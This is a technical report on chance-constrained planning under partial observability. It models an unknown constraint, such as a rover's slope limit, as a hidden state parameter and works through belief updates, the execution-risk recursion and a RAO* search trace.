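# Unknown constraints as hidden state in risk-bounded planning under partial observability

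## Beliefs, chance constraints and constraints that are not known

Risk-bounded planning means choosing actions under uncertainty while limiting the probability of breaking a constraint. For example, a planetary rover may have to collect samples while keeping its chance of tipping over below 5%. Most work in the field assumes that the forbidden states are known and that the only uncertainty is whether the agent will end up in one of them. Often the forbidden states are not known. There may be no data on how steep a slope the rover's wheels can hold on a new kind of soil, and the planner then has to keep the probability of exceeding that limit low without an exact value for it.

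One approach treats the unknown part of the constraint as hidden state, which the agent estimates from observations much as it estimates its own position. A single planner can then weigh the task, the risk of violating the constraint and the value of gathering more information. The approach builds on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of decisions under partial information, and on chance constraints, a way of writing risk limits that dates from the 1950s.

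### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the state of the world is hidden and the agent sees it only through noisy observations. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it by finite sets of states $S$, actions $A$ and observations $O$, plus the following:

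- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- an observation function $Z(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks rewards that come later;
- an initial belief $b_0$.

A belief is the probability distribution over hidden states, given all actions and observations so far. At each step the agent acts, the state changes out of its sight, an observation arrives, and the agent revises its belief by Bayes' theorem:

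$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} b_t(s)\,T(s,a,s'), \qquad b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{u} Z(u,a,o)\,\bar b(u)}$$

The first equation computes the predicted belief from the old belief and the effects of the action $a$. In the second, the factor $Z$ gives more weight to states that make the actual observation $o$ likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an example from Ho and colleagues, a rover faces a tunnel that is rocky with probability 0.5, and its sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time. The terrain does not change, so the prediction step does not change the belief. After a report of rock, the weight on "rocky" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the weight on "clear" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing 0.4 by the total of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.8 that the tunnel is rocky. A second, independent report of rock would raise it to about 0.94. *Risk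 Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) explains that an exact update is rarely practical for general beliefs over continuous states, and that planners typically keep a set of sampled states, or particles, which they update with each observation.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of actions and observations. "Scan the tunnel, then turn back if the scan shows rock" is a policy, and so is a fixed route, which ignores the observations. In an ordinary POMDP, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to future reward, so a policy can take the belief as its only input, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward from $b_0$. With constraints, the belief alone may not be enough, because two histories can end in the same belief with different accumulated costs,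 and a planner that tracks those costs has to distinguish between them.

### Limits on cost and limits on probability

A designer can make a planner more careful by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the planner breaks a constraint. Suppose a risky plan earns 5 more than a safe one and causes a violation with probability 0.01. The planner takes the risky plan if the penalty is below 500 and the safe one if it is above 500, so a designer who picks 400 or 600 has made a decision about acceptable risk without specifying a probability. Khonji and Khalifa (2023), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions*, follow earlier work by Undurti and How in objecting that penalties can produce policies that are far too risky or far too cautious. They add that tuning the penalties by hand burdens the designer, who can hardly test every scenario.

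In present usage, a chance constraint requires the probability of violating a constraint to be at most a stated limit, the risk bound $\Delta$. The term comes from Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), which dealt with industrial planning over time; an early application was scheduling heating oil. They looked for decision rules to apply in sequence under uncertainty, first determining the optimal probability distributions and then approximating these as closely as possible with rules of a prescribed form. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an explicit limit lets an operator or regulator set the level of caution in meaningful terms and trade it openly against performance. If no plan meets the bound, the constraints help to locate the source of the risk, and the passenger can adjust the destination or the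 deadline.

When an agent acts many times, a low bound on the risk of each step can still allow a high risk over the whole run. A robot that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a collision, has about a 63% chance of at least one collision. This report therefore uses the violation probability, which is the probability, under the model and a given policy, that the agent breaks the constraint at least once during execution.

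Two extensions of the POMDP put limits of this general kind on a policy. A constrained POMDP (C-POMDP) adds a cost $C(s,a)$ to the model and asks for the highest expected reward while expected total cost stays within a limit $\hat c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \hat c$$

Energy use is the usual example. A chance-constrained POMDP (CC-POMDP), the problem for which Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, developed a planner, has a set $F$ of forbidden states instead of a cost. It asks for the highest expected reward while the violation probability stays within the risk bound:

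$$\Pr\big(s_t \in F \text{ for at least one } t\big) \le \Delta$$

A plan that meets a limit on average can still exceed it in many individual runs. If a robot has 100 units of charge and its plan uses 50 units with probability 0.7 but would need 180 with probability 0.3, its expected consumption is 89, which is under the limit, yet it runs out of charge in three runs out of ten. A planner can also bound the probability of a bad total directly. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives the example of a gambler who maximises expected profit but wants the loss to stay below a set amount with probability 0.9. That constraint applies to the payoff of a whole run, whereas a CC-POMDP marks particular states as off limits.

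Despite the difference in form, the C-POMDP can express the CC-POMDP's constraint exactly. Charge a cost of 1 at the first violation and nothing at any other time, and do not discount it. Each run then has a total cost of 1 if the agent ever enters a forbidden state and 0 if it never does. The expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] = \Pr(\text{at least one violation}),$$

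and setting $\hat c = \Delta$ makes the two constraints the same.

The charge must apply only to the first violation, and it must not be discounted. Khonji and Khalifa describe a robot on a small grid that has to make two moves past a fire, each with a 0.1 chance of sliding into it. The violation probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, since the robot makes the second move only if it avoids the fire on the first. If it could survive the fire and make the second move anyway, a charge of 1 for every slide would total 0.2 in expectation. Charging every violation never understates the violation probability, but it can rule out acceptable plans. For example, it would reject this plan under a bound of 0.195, even though the true probability is 0.19. Discounting understates the probability, so it can admit plans that exceed the bound. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the charge for a violation at step 20 is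 only about 0.36, so a limit of 0.05 on the expected discounted charge would admit a plan that breaks the constraint at that step with probability 0.13.

To count only the first violation, the model must record whether one has already happened, which takes one extra bit in the state. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, get the same effect by allowing no actions after a forbidden state, so a run cannot contain a second violation. However, an agent that stops also loses any reward it could have collected later. They prove more generally that any CC-POMDP reduces to a C-POMDP, so an algorithm for the second problem also solves the first. The converse does not hold in general, because costs such as energy can take many different values.

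A planner can solve an ordinary POMDP with a fixed, short horizon in polynomial time, but Khonji, Jasour and Williams show that adding either constraint makes the problem NP-hard, even with two steps and a fully visible state. The best policy for a C-POMDP may also have to choose at random between a bold plan and a cautious one. Khonji, Jasour and Williams doubt that users would trust such a policy in a safety-critical system, and they compute deterministic policies.

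### Not knowing where one is, and not knowing the limit

In all these definitions the designer specifies the forbidden set $F$ as part of the model, though the agent may be unsure whether it is inside $F$. This covers a great deal of practical uncertainty. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne mention wheel slip, which makes a vehicle's motion unpredictable, and position estimates that are probability distributions rather than points. A car with a poor position estimate may be too close to a kerb, but the kerb's location and the required clearance are both in its model.

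An agent may know its location and the angle of the ground to a fraction of a degree without knowing the limit on that angle. This happens when the grip of the soil is unknown. Similarly, when a robot arm has picked up a box of unknown weight, its joint ratings are known, but which movements would overload the joints depends on the weight of the box.

Rules that a robot infers from human demonstrations are a third source, and Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, work the case out in detail. They describe the unknown constraint by a parameter $\theta$ and a function $g$, which sort every configuration $\kappa$ (a position, say, or a set of joint angles) into a safe or an unsafe set:

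$$\mathcal{S}(\theta) = \{\kappa : g(\kappa,\theta) \le 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{A}(\theta) = \{\kappa : g(\kappa,\theta) > 0\}$$

If the forbidden region is a box, $\theta$ is the position of its sides. The robot watches a person steer around the box and infers which values of $\theta$ would make that path safe and impossible to improve with a small change. Usually many values fit, often infinitely many. A path that passes close to one corner of the box gives information about the two sides that meet there but leaves the far sides undetermined. Chou and colleagues point out that a few demonstrations in a cluttered home will not reach every constraint that matters, so they keep a belief over $\theta$. They start from a prior, remove every value inconsistent with the demonstrations, and rescale the rest, which is Bayes' theorem with a likelihood that is either constant or zero.

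The constraint parameter $\theta$, meaning any unknown quantity that determines which states or actions are forbidden, stays fixed throughout the task, whereas position error partly renews as the agent moves. This difference affects how risk accumulates. Suppose that crossing a ledge carries a 0.2 chance of a violation. If the chance comes from independent slips, five crossings raise the probability of at least one violation to about 0.67. If it comes entirely from doubt about a fixed limit, the probability stays at 0.2, because either every crossing breaks the rule or none does. A better position sensor does not reduce doubt about the limit, but a test of the ledge might resolve it.

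The distinction between the two depends partly on how the problem is modelled. In the cave example, the designer knows what rock does to the wheels, and the rover is unsure whether the tunnel has any. One could equally treat the rule about the tunnel ("keep out" or "free to enter") as the unknown, but a planner that stores $F$ as a fixed list cannot represent an unknown rule.

### A rover with an unknown slope limit

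An invented example has all the parts of the problem. A rover knows exactly where it is and how steep the ground ahead is, but not which of two slope limits applies. The limit is strict with probability 0.2 and lax with probability 0.8. The direct route to its goal crosses a slope that the lax limit allows and the strict limit forbids. A detour crosses only slopes that both limits allow. Before choosing a route, the rover can scan the ground, and the scan identifies the limit correctly 90% of the time, whichever limit applies.

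| Action | Effect on reward | If the limit is strict | If the limit is lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | +10 | violation | no violation |
| Detour | +4 | no violation | no violation |
| Scan | −1 | reports "strict" with probability 0.9 | reports "lax" with probability 0.9 |

The rover earns the reward of 10 for the direct route even when it breaks the limit, so only the risk bound discourages a violation. The scan is an information-gathering action. It reduces the rover's reward but carries no risk itself, and the rover would take it only because the observation narrows its belief.

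What the rover may do depends on $\Delta$ and on when the bound applies. There are three positions on when to apply it. The first is to bound the risk once at the outset, as the basic CC-POMDP does, so that the limit holds on average over everything the rover might later observe. The second is to bound it at every belief, so that the limit must hold again after each possible sequence of observations. Ho and colleagues defend a version of this for expected costs. The third is to obey all plausible constraints and replan as evidence arrives. Chou and colleagues also replan, but they accept a small probability of violation because obeying every candidate constraint at once often leaves the robot no route.

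## How an unknown constraint becomes part of the hidden state

A planner that stores the forbidden states as a fixed list can represent an unknown rule if each entry pairs a physical state with a value of the constraint parameter $\theta$. The rover's slope limit is unknown, but standing on a 20-degree slope would break a 15-degree limit and not a 25-degree one. Once $\theta$ is part of the hidden state, the list contains no uncertainty, and the belief covers both the rule and the rover's surroundings.

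### The augmented model

Let $x$ be the physical state, and let the augmented state be the pair $(x,\theta)$. In the rover example, suppose the strict limit is 15 degrees, the lax limit is 25 degrees and the slope on the direct route is 20 degrees. There are four places (the start, the slope, the detour and the goal) and two possible limits, which gives eight augmented states. The designer derives the rest of the model from the ordinary model in four steps.

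1. The forbidden set becomes a set of pairs, $\tilde F = \{(x,\theta) : g(x,\theta) > 0\}$. Here $g$ is the angle of the ground at $x$ minus the limit $\theta$. It is 5 on the slope under the strict limit and −5 under the lax one, so $\tilde F$ has a single member. If the rule concerns actions and not places, the designer includes the latest action in $x$.
2. The physical state moves as before and $\theta$ stays where it is:

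$$\tilde T\big((x,\theta),a,(x',\theta')\big) = \begin{cases} T(x,a,x') & \text{if } \theta'=\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

3. The observation function takes $\theta$ as an extra argument, $Z(x',\theta,a,o)$. The 90% accuracy of the rover's scan enters the model here. For a position sensor, $Z$ is the same for every $\theta$.
4. The initial belief $b_0(x,\theta)$ now includes a prior over the rule: 0.2 on (start, strict) and 0.8 on (start, lax).

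The result is an ordinary CC-POMDP. The planner maximises expected reward subject to

$$\Pr\big(g(x_t,\theta) > 0 \text{ for at least one } t\big) \le \Delta,$$

where the probability covers both the uncertainty about motion and the uncertainty about the rule. The bound is therefore an average over $\theta$. The direct route has a violation probability of 0.2, but if the limit is in fact strict, the rover breaks it every time it takes that route.

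The designer also has to decide how much of the world one $\theta$ covers. If sand and gravel have different limits, $\theta$ is a list with two entries, and the prior determines whether the rover can use evidence about one limit to estimate the other. If a limit can change during the task, such as when rain wets the soil, it needs its own transition rule in step 2, and evidence about it loses value over time. Everything below assumes $\theta$ is fixed.

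### Updating the joint belief

Bayes' theorem applies to pairs exactly as it did to states. After action $a$ and observation $o$,

$$b_{t+1}(x',\theta) = \frac{Z(x',\theta,a,o)\sum_x T(x,a,x')\,b_t(x,\theta)}{\sum_{u,\vartheta} Z(u,\vartheta,a,o)\sum_x T(x,a,u)\,b_t(x,\vartheta)}$$

The sum in the numerator runs over $x$ only, since no transition leads from one value of $\theta$ to another.

The planner needs a joint belief over position and the rule, because an observation often links the two, and multiplying separate beliefs can then give the wrong risk. Suppose the rover is equally likely to be on gentle or steep ground, and the limit is independently strict with probability 0.2. Its wheels slip with probability 0.9 if the ground is steep and the limit strict, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. After a slip, the probability of steep ground and a strict limit together, which is the forbidden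 combination, is 0.5. The separate probabilities are about 0.72 for steep ground and 0.56 for a strict limit, and their product is only 0.40. A planner that multiplied them would understate the current risk by a fifth.

In many problems the agent can see $x$, and only $\theta$ is hidden. Researchers call this case mixed observability. The belief then reduces to the known $x$ and a distribution over $\theta$, and the transition probabilities cancel:

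$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{Z(x',\theta,a,o)\,b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta} Z(x',\vartheta,a,o)\,b_t(\vartheta)}$$

If a scan reports "strict", the rover's probability that the limit is strict rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If it reports "lax", the probability falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. When a robot knows its own state, it needs a belief only over the rules, which can greatly reduce computation. With 1,000 places and 10 candidate rules, that belief has nine free numbers, whereas a general belief over places and rules has 9,999. The problem that Chou and colleagues pose for learning from demonstrations has this structure.

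Particle approximations of the belief work less well for a fixed, continuous $\theta$. Random motion spreads out the position samples, but the samples of $\theta$ keep their initial values. If the planner discards every particle near the true limit, resampling only copies the values that remain. The designer has to start with many values or add new ones later.

### The link to Bayes-adaptive models

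Bayes-adaptive models treat unknown dynamics in the same way. Suppose a rover does not know the probability of getting stuck in loose sand. It can start with a uniform prior, which is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. If it then makes nine crossings and gets stuck once, the counts become nine successes and two failures, and its estimate is 2/11, or about 0.18. The planner adds the two counts to the state, so it can account for how another crossing would change them when it computes that crossing's value. With an unknown constraint, the distribution over $\theta$ replaces the counts.

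An agent that can see its own movements learns about their dynamics whenever it moves, but a constraint parameter may have no visible effect. For example, a robot that enters a room its owner considers private may later observe exactly what it would have observed if it had been free to enter. Whether the robot can learn the rule depends entirely on how $Z$ varies with $\theta$. Some parameters affect both the constraint and the dynamics. The grip of the soil, for instance, affects both the safe angle and how far the wheels slip. In that case the designer lets $T$ depend on $\theta$ too, so the agent's movements provide evidence about the limit.

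Approximations that work well for small uncertainties can fail here. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) criticizes Delage and Mannor's method for Gaussian uncertainty about rewards and transitions because its safety guarantees are accurate only if the uncertainty about the transitions is small. The uncertainty is not small when the belief is divided between limits of 15 and 25 degrees. The average limit is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 25 = 23 degrees, so a planner that replaced the belief with its average would treat the 20-degree slope as perfectly safe. The planner needs the whole distribution to account for the 0.2 probability that the slope exceeds the limit.

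### The execution-risk recursion

To enforce the bound, a planner must compute the violation probability of a policy that may branch after every observation. Santana and colleagues derived a recursion for this probability in terms of execution risk, the probability that a policy will violate a constraint from a given belief onward. Their derivation applies unchanged to augmented states.

Let $r(b)$ be the probability, under belief $b$, that the agent is in violation now:

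$$r(b) = \sum_{(x,\theta)\in\tilde F} b(x,\theta)$$

A policy breaks the constraint from now on if the agent is in violation now, or if it is safe now and violates later. These cases exclude each other, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = r(b) + \big(1-r(b)\big)\Pr(\text{violation later} \mid \text{safe now}).$$

To compute the last factor, the planner removes the forbidden pairs from the belief and rescales the rest:

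$$b^{\text{safe}}(x,\theta) = \begin{cases} b(x,\theta)\,/\,\big(1-r(b)\big) & \text{if } g(x,\theta)\le 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then applies the policy's next action $a$ to $b^{\text{safe}}$. Each observation $o$ arrives with some probability $\Pr(o \mid b^{\text{safe}},a)$ and leads to a successor belief $\bar b_o$, from which the planner has to solve the same problem again. The execution risk is therefore

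$$er(b,\pi) = r(b) + \big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b^{\text{safe}},a)\; er(\bar b_o,\pi),$$

and at the last step it is simply $r(b)$.

Later papers confirm this form. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, by Khonji, Jasour and Williams, adopts execution risk and defines the same rescaled beliefs. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, by Zhitnikov and Indelman, starts from the probability that a whole trajectory is safe. It derives a nested product of the probability of being safe now, the expected probability of being safe at the next step, and so on, with each belief conditioned on safety so far. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe the result as very close to Santana and colleagues' equation. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the recursion above.

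The term $er(\bar b_o,\pi)$ depends on everything the policy does after $o$, so a planner cannot evaluate an action's risk from the current step alone. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) identifies this dependence as the reason earlier solution methods needed strong heuristics or were limited to relatively small problems, even when states were fully visible. The RAO* planner uses the recursion to search over policies.

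### Ten crossings of the same ledge

Conditioning on safety matters most when $\theta$ is fixed. In the earlier example, an unknown limit forbids the ledge with probability 0.2. Suppose the rover crosses that ledge ten times. On the first crossing, $r(b)$ is 0.2. The planner then conditions on that crossing having been safe, which rules out the strict limit and puts all the probability on the lax one. Every later crossing therefore has a risk of 0, and the execution risk over all ten crossings is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

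A planner that does not condition on the earlier crossings would use 0.2 again at each one, treating the crossings as independent, and get $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.893. A planner might also add up the risks. For joint chance constraints, Ono, Pavone and colleagues, in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, use a conservative version of this. They limit the expected number of violations because a sum, unlike a joint probability, fits the step-by-step structure of dynamic programming. For the ledge, the sum is 2, which is uninformative as an upper bound on the violation probability because any probability is at most 1.

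| Method | 1 crossing | 3 crossings | 10 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit governs all crossings (correct here) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Crossings treated as independent | 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.893 |
| Risks added | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2, so no useful bound |

The error also affects small risks. Suppose the ledge has a 0.02 probability of being unsafe and the risk bound is 0.05. A planner using either of the wrong methods allows only two crossings, although the rover's total risk stays at 0.02 however many times it crosses.

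Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the joint constraint becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. This is a serious problem when every step brings a new chance of a slip. But uncertainty about a fixed constraint adds to the total violation probability only until the agent has taken the most demanding action in its plan. If the rover crosses slopes of 10, 14 and 20 degrees under one unknown limit, its violation probability is the probability that the limit is below 20 degrees.

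Most real tasks combine both sources of risk. Suppose the load shifts unpredictably, so that each crossing causes a violation with probability 0.5 if the limit is strict and never if it is lax. The first crossing has a risk of 0.1. If it is safe, the probability of the strict limit falls from 0.2 to 0.1/0.9, about 0.11, so the second crossing has a risk of about 0.056. The recursion gives a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056 = 0.15 for both. Over ten crossings the total approaches but never exceeds 0.2, whereas treating the crossings as independent would give 0.65.

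Assuming independence can also understate the risk. Suppose exactly one of five ledges is forbidden, with each equally likely. A rover that crosses all five is certain to break the rule, but the calculation that assumes independence gives a probability of only 0.67. In the recursion, each safe crossing raises the risk of the next, from 0.2 to 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and finally 1. In general, the joint risk is at least the largest of the separate risks and at most their sum, and the joint distribution over $\theta$ determines where it falls. A planner that does not know how the risks are related can therefore still use their sum as a safe upper bound.

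### Two beliefs with different uses

The planner uses the belief conditioned on safety to avoid counting a second violation in the same run. This belief can differ from the agent's own. After the rover crosses the ledge once, the belief conditioned on safety gives the strict limit a probability of 0. If the rover cannot detect a violation, its own belief still gives the strict limit a probability of 0.2, because a crossing with no sign of a violation is equally likely under both limits.

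The two beliefs agree if the agent always notices a violation. Since the model of Khonji, Jasour and Williams ends the run at a violation, an agent that is still choosing actions knows it has been safe so far. This fits a rover that tips over, but not a robot that enters a private room unawares. Ending the run at that violation would give the modeled robot information that the real one lacks. *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs with and Without Cost Observations* (Hou et al., 2016) similarly distinguishes agents that can observe their costs from agents that cannot, in problems with a limit on total cost, and shows that the difference affects empirical results.

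When the beliefs differ, they also predict different observations. Suppose the rover crosses the ledge without feedback and then scans the ground. The probability that the scan returns "strict" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 under the rover's own belief and 0.1 under the safety-conditioned belief. The planner needs the first probability to compute expected reward and the second to compute execution risk.

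In a small problem, the planner can list every observation and keep both sets of probabilities. With continuous observations, it has to sample. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that sampling from both distributions would require two trees of future beliefs, with no clear way to apply one policy to both. They sample from the agent's own distribution and weight each observation in the risk calculation by its probability under the safety-conditioned belief divided by its probability under the agent's own belief. In the example, a report of "strict" has a weight of 0.1/0.26, about 0.38, and a report of "lax" has a weight of 0.9/0.74, about 1.22.

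One shortcut uses the safety-conditioned distribution for both purposes. In a target-tracking simulation, it cut planning time by about two thirds compared with the weighted method. The shortcut is reasonable when each step's risk is small, because the two beliefs are then similar. With an unknown rule they can differ widely, as at the ledge, and the planner would compute the value of later actions as if the rover had learned that the limit was lax.

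A planner that restarts its risk accounting partway through a task can assign a different risk to the same action. Suppose the rover crosses the ledge once without feedback and then plans afresh from its own belief. A second crossing again has a risk of 0.2. In the original accounting, the second crossing added no risk, because it could only repeat a violation that had already happened. Both figures are correct, because the first measures the risk of a violation during the rest of the run, while the second measures how much the crossing adds to the risk over the whole run.

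### What can count as evidence

Anything that is more likely under some values of $\theta$ than under others can change the belief. The designer has to write down those likelihoods. The main sources of evidence differ in the resources they require, in their risk, and in how easily the designer can get the likelihoods wrong.

Remote sensing, such as the rover's scan, provides evidence before the agent commits itself and usually carries little risk, but its errors may repeat. Two independent reports of "strict" would raise the rover's probability of "strict" from 0.2 to about 0.95. But if dust on the lens caused an error in the first report, it will probably cause the same error in the second, so the second report adds almost nothing. The designer can allow for this by adding the condition of the lens to the hidden state.

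Contact gives more direct evidence. Touching a surface with a robot arm reveals where the surface is, and a wheel that begins to slide is near its traction limit. Chou and colleagues update the robot's belief with constraint data of this kind, which it collects while carrying out its plan. But if the rule forbids touching the surface, the measurement is a violation, and the planner has to count its probability towards the risk bound.

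An agent can also learn from having done something without apparent harm. How much it learns depends on the probability $d$ that it would have noticed a violation. After one quiet crossing, the rover's probability for the strict limit is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d)+0.8}.$$

With $d = 0$ the probability stays at 0.2, and with $d = 1$ it falls to 0, which is the safety-conditioned belief. A detector that catches three violations in four ($d = 0.75$) lowers it to about 0.06. Survival is therefore weak evidence about rules whose violation leaves no trace. It also can't reduce the risk of the crossing that produced it, though it may help with later ones.

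Demonstrations usually come before the task, so their effect is already in the initial belief.

Finally, the agent may be able to ask an operator. In the model, asking is an action that takes a little time, and the answer is an observation whose likelihood reflects how often the operator is right. An operator who has misread the manual will give the same wrong answer if asked again, so the designer should not treat repeated answers as independent. For rules that nobody has written down, such as which rooms are private, asking may be the only way to distinguish one value of $\theta$ from another.

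### Published work close to this construction

No published work appears to combine a fixed constraint parameter in the hidden state, a bound on the probability of ever violating the constraint, and a policy that plans for what it may learn. However, the definition of a CC-POMDP doesn't restrict what a state is, so when the sets of physical states and candidate rules are finite, the augmented model is also a CC-POMDP, and the recursion and hardness results for CC-POMDPs apply to it.

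Chou and colleagues come closest. Ideally, they would find a policy that maps a prior over $\theta$, a starting state and the constraint observations so far to the next control, while minimising either the expected number of violations or the expected task cost. They treat this problem as intractable, and in practice they compute a fixed trajectory that is safe with a set probability under the current belief, follow it, update the belief and plan again. A fixed trajectory has no branches for different observations, so the planner does not account for the value of the information an action might reveal.

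In other work, the hidden state includes something that determines safety but is not described as a rule. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models and Semantic Safety Awareness* (2025) concerns a robot that is uncertain about the geometry of a scene and the classes of the objects in it. The probability of safety is an expectation over every possible assignment of classes to objects. Ten objects with three possible classes each give 59,049 assignments. The paper's main computational result is that, under certain conditions, the computation needed for the estimate grows polynomially rather than exponentially. An unknown constraint with many separate parts would need a similar reduction. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, the uncertainty comes from other agents that can each choose among several manoeuvres, and the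 planner treats the problem as a CC-POMDP. A driver's choice of manoeuvre determines which parts of the road are dangerous, much as $\theta$ does, but the driver can choose again a few seconds later.

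## One risk bound for the whole task: the RAO* planner

The designer of a rover mission usually cares much more about whether the rover is lost than about when. This is the main reason to impose the risk bound $\Delta$ once, on the whole execution as seen from the initial belief. If $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the model is right, a fleet of 100 rovers will lose at most five on average, and an engineer can weigh that figure against the price of a rover. Deriving such a figure from limits on single steps or single beliefs takes further calculation.

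A single bound also lets the planner take risks where they add the most reward. Suppose a rover visits two sites, and at each one a risky route adds 0.04 to the violation probability. The risky route yields 20 more reward than the safe one at site A and 2 more at site B. Splitting a bound of 0.05 evenly allows 0.025 per site, which rules out both risky routes. With one bound for the whole task, the planner takes the risky route at A and the safe one at B. It can also divide risk unevenly between possible observations, accepting more after those that make a risk worthwhile.

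Adding constraints to the initial risk bound can only shrink the set of policies the planner can choose from. A planner constrained only by that bound can therefore achieve at least as much expected reward as one that must also meet other limits. Anyone who wants the extra limits has to explain what is wrong with a policy the limits exclude, given that its overall violation probability was acceptable.

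Planners that minimise risk give up more reward. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, presents bounded risk partly as a way to avoid the conservatism of minimum-risk planning. In the example of the rover with the unknown slope limit, a minimum-risk planner always takes the detour and earns 4. A planner with a risk bound of 0.05 can scan first and take the direct route if the scan reports "lax", which earns 7.44 on average.

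### How RAO* searches

RAO* (Risk-bounded AO*), a planner by Santana and colleagues, extends AO*, an older search method for plans that branch. At each belief, such a plan needs one action and a continuation for every observation that could follow that action. The search therefore works on a graph of beliefs in which each link joins one belief to several successors.

The full graph is usually too large to build. With three actions and two possible observations after each, every belief has six successors, and ten steps lead to about 60 million beliefs. RAO* leaves most of them out by using two estimates for beliefs that it has not yet explored. The reward heuristic estimates the reward still available and never puts it too low. The risk heuristic, written $h(b)$ here, estimates the execution risk and never puts it too high:

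$$h(b) \le er(b,\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Researchers call such estimates admissible. Both are optimistic, so the planner can safely discard any action whose estimated risk exceeds the bound.

The search repeats a short cycle:

1. It follows the best plan found so far to a belief that it has not explored.
2. It lists the actions available there and computes the successor belief for each possible observation.
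3. It derives a risk limit for each successor from the limit at the current belief.
4. It discards actions whose optimistic risk exceeds the limit.
5. It works back towards the initial belief, recalculates reward and risk along the way, and switches to a different action wherever that now looks better.

It stops when the best plan contains no unexplored beliefs.

The limits in step 3 follow from the execution-risk recursion. Let $\Delta_b$ be the limit at belief $b$, which is $\Delta$ at the start, and let $p_o$ be the probability of observation $o$ given that the agent is safe at $b$. If the planner takes action $a$, the plan after a particular observation $o'$ must satisfy

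$$er(\bar b_{o'},\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_{o'}}\left[\frac{\Delta_b - r(b)}{1-r(b)} \;-\; \sum_{o\neq o'} p_o\, er(\bar b_o,\pi)\right].$$

The fraction in the brackets is the risk that remains after the planner has accounted for a violation at $b$ itself. The sum is the part that the other branches use. Since the planner doesn't yet know the risk of branches it has not explored, it puts $h$ in their place, which makes the limit looser than the true one. It can discard $a$ as soon as

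$$r(b) + \big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o p_o\,h(\bar b_o) > \Delta_b.$$

Dividing by $p_{o'}$ can give an unlikely observation a high risk limit. If $\Delta$ is 0.05 and neither $b$ nor the other branches carry any risk, the plan after an observation of probability 0.1 may have an execution risk of 0.5. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, by Zhitnikov and Indelman, describes RAO* as enforcing the chance constraint from every nonterminal belief, and credits it with partly correcting the averaging over observations. This is true in that every belief has a limit, but limits derived this way guarantee only the bound at the outset, and some can be far above $\Delta$.

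### A trace on the augmented state

Suppose RAO* plans on the augmented model from the rover example, with at most one scan allowed and a risk bound of 0.05. The reward heuristic is 10 wherever the rover has not yet chosen a route, since no route earns more. The risk heuristic includes only the risk at the belief itself.

At the initial belief, the planner evaluates all three actions. The direct route leads to a belief in which the rover is on the slope and violates a constraint with probability 0.2, so the planner discards it. The detour earns 4 with no risk. The scan reduces the reward by 1 and leads to two beliefs, one for each report. The heuristic value is 10 at both, so the scan's estimated value is 9. This is higher than the detour's 4, so the planner explores the scan further.

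| Belief explored | Best plan so far | Estimated reward | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | Scan, then undecided | 9 | 0 |
| After "lax" (probability 0.74) | Scan; direct if "lax"; undecided if "strict" | 9 | 0.02 |
| After "strict" (probability 0.26) | Scan; direct if "lax"; detour if "strict" | 7.44 | 0.02 |

After a report of "lax", the direct route has a risk of about 0.027, within the limit of 0.05/0.74, or about 0.068. That branch uses 0.02 of the total 0.05, which leaves a limit of 0.03/0.26, or about 0.12, after a report of "strict". The direct route has a risk of 0.69 after that report, so the planner discards it and takes the detour. The finished plan is still better than an immediate detour, and the search ends.

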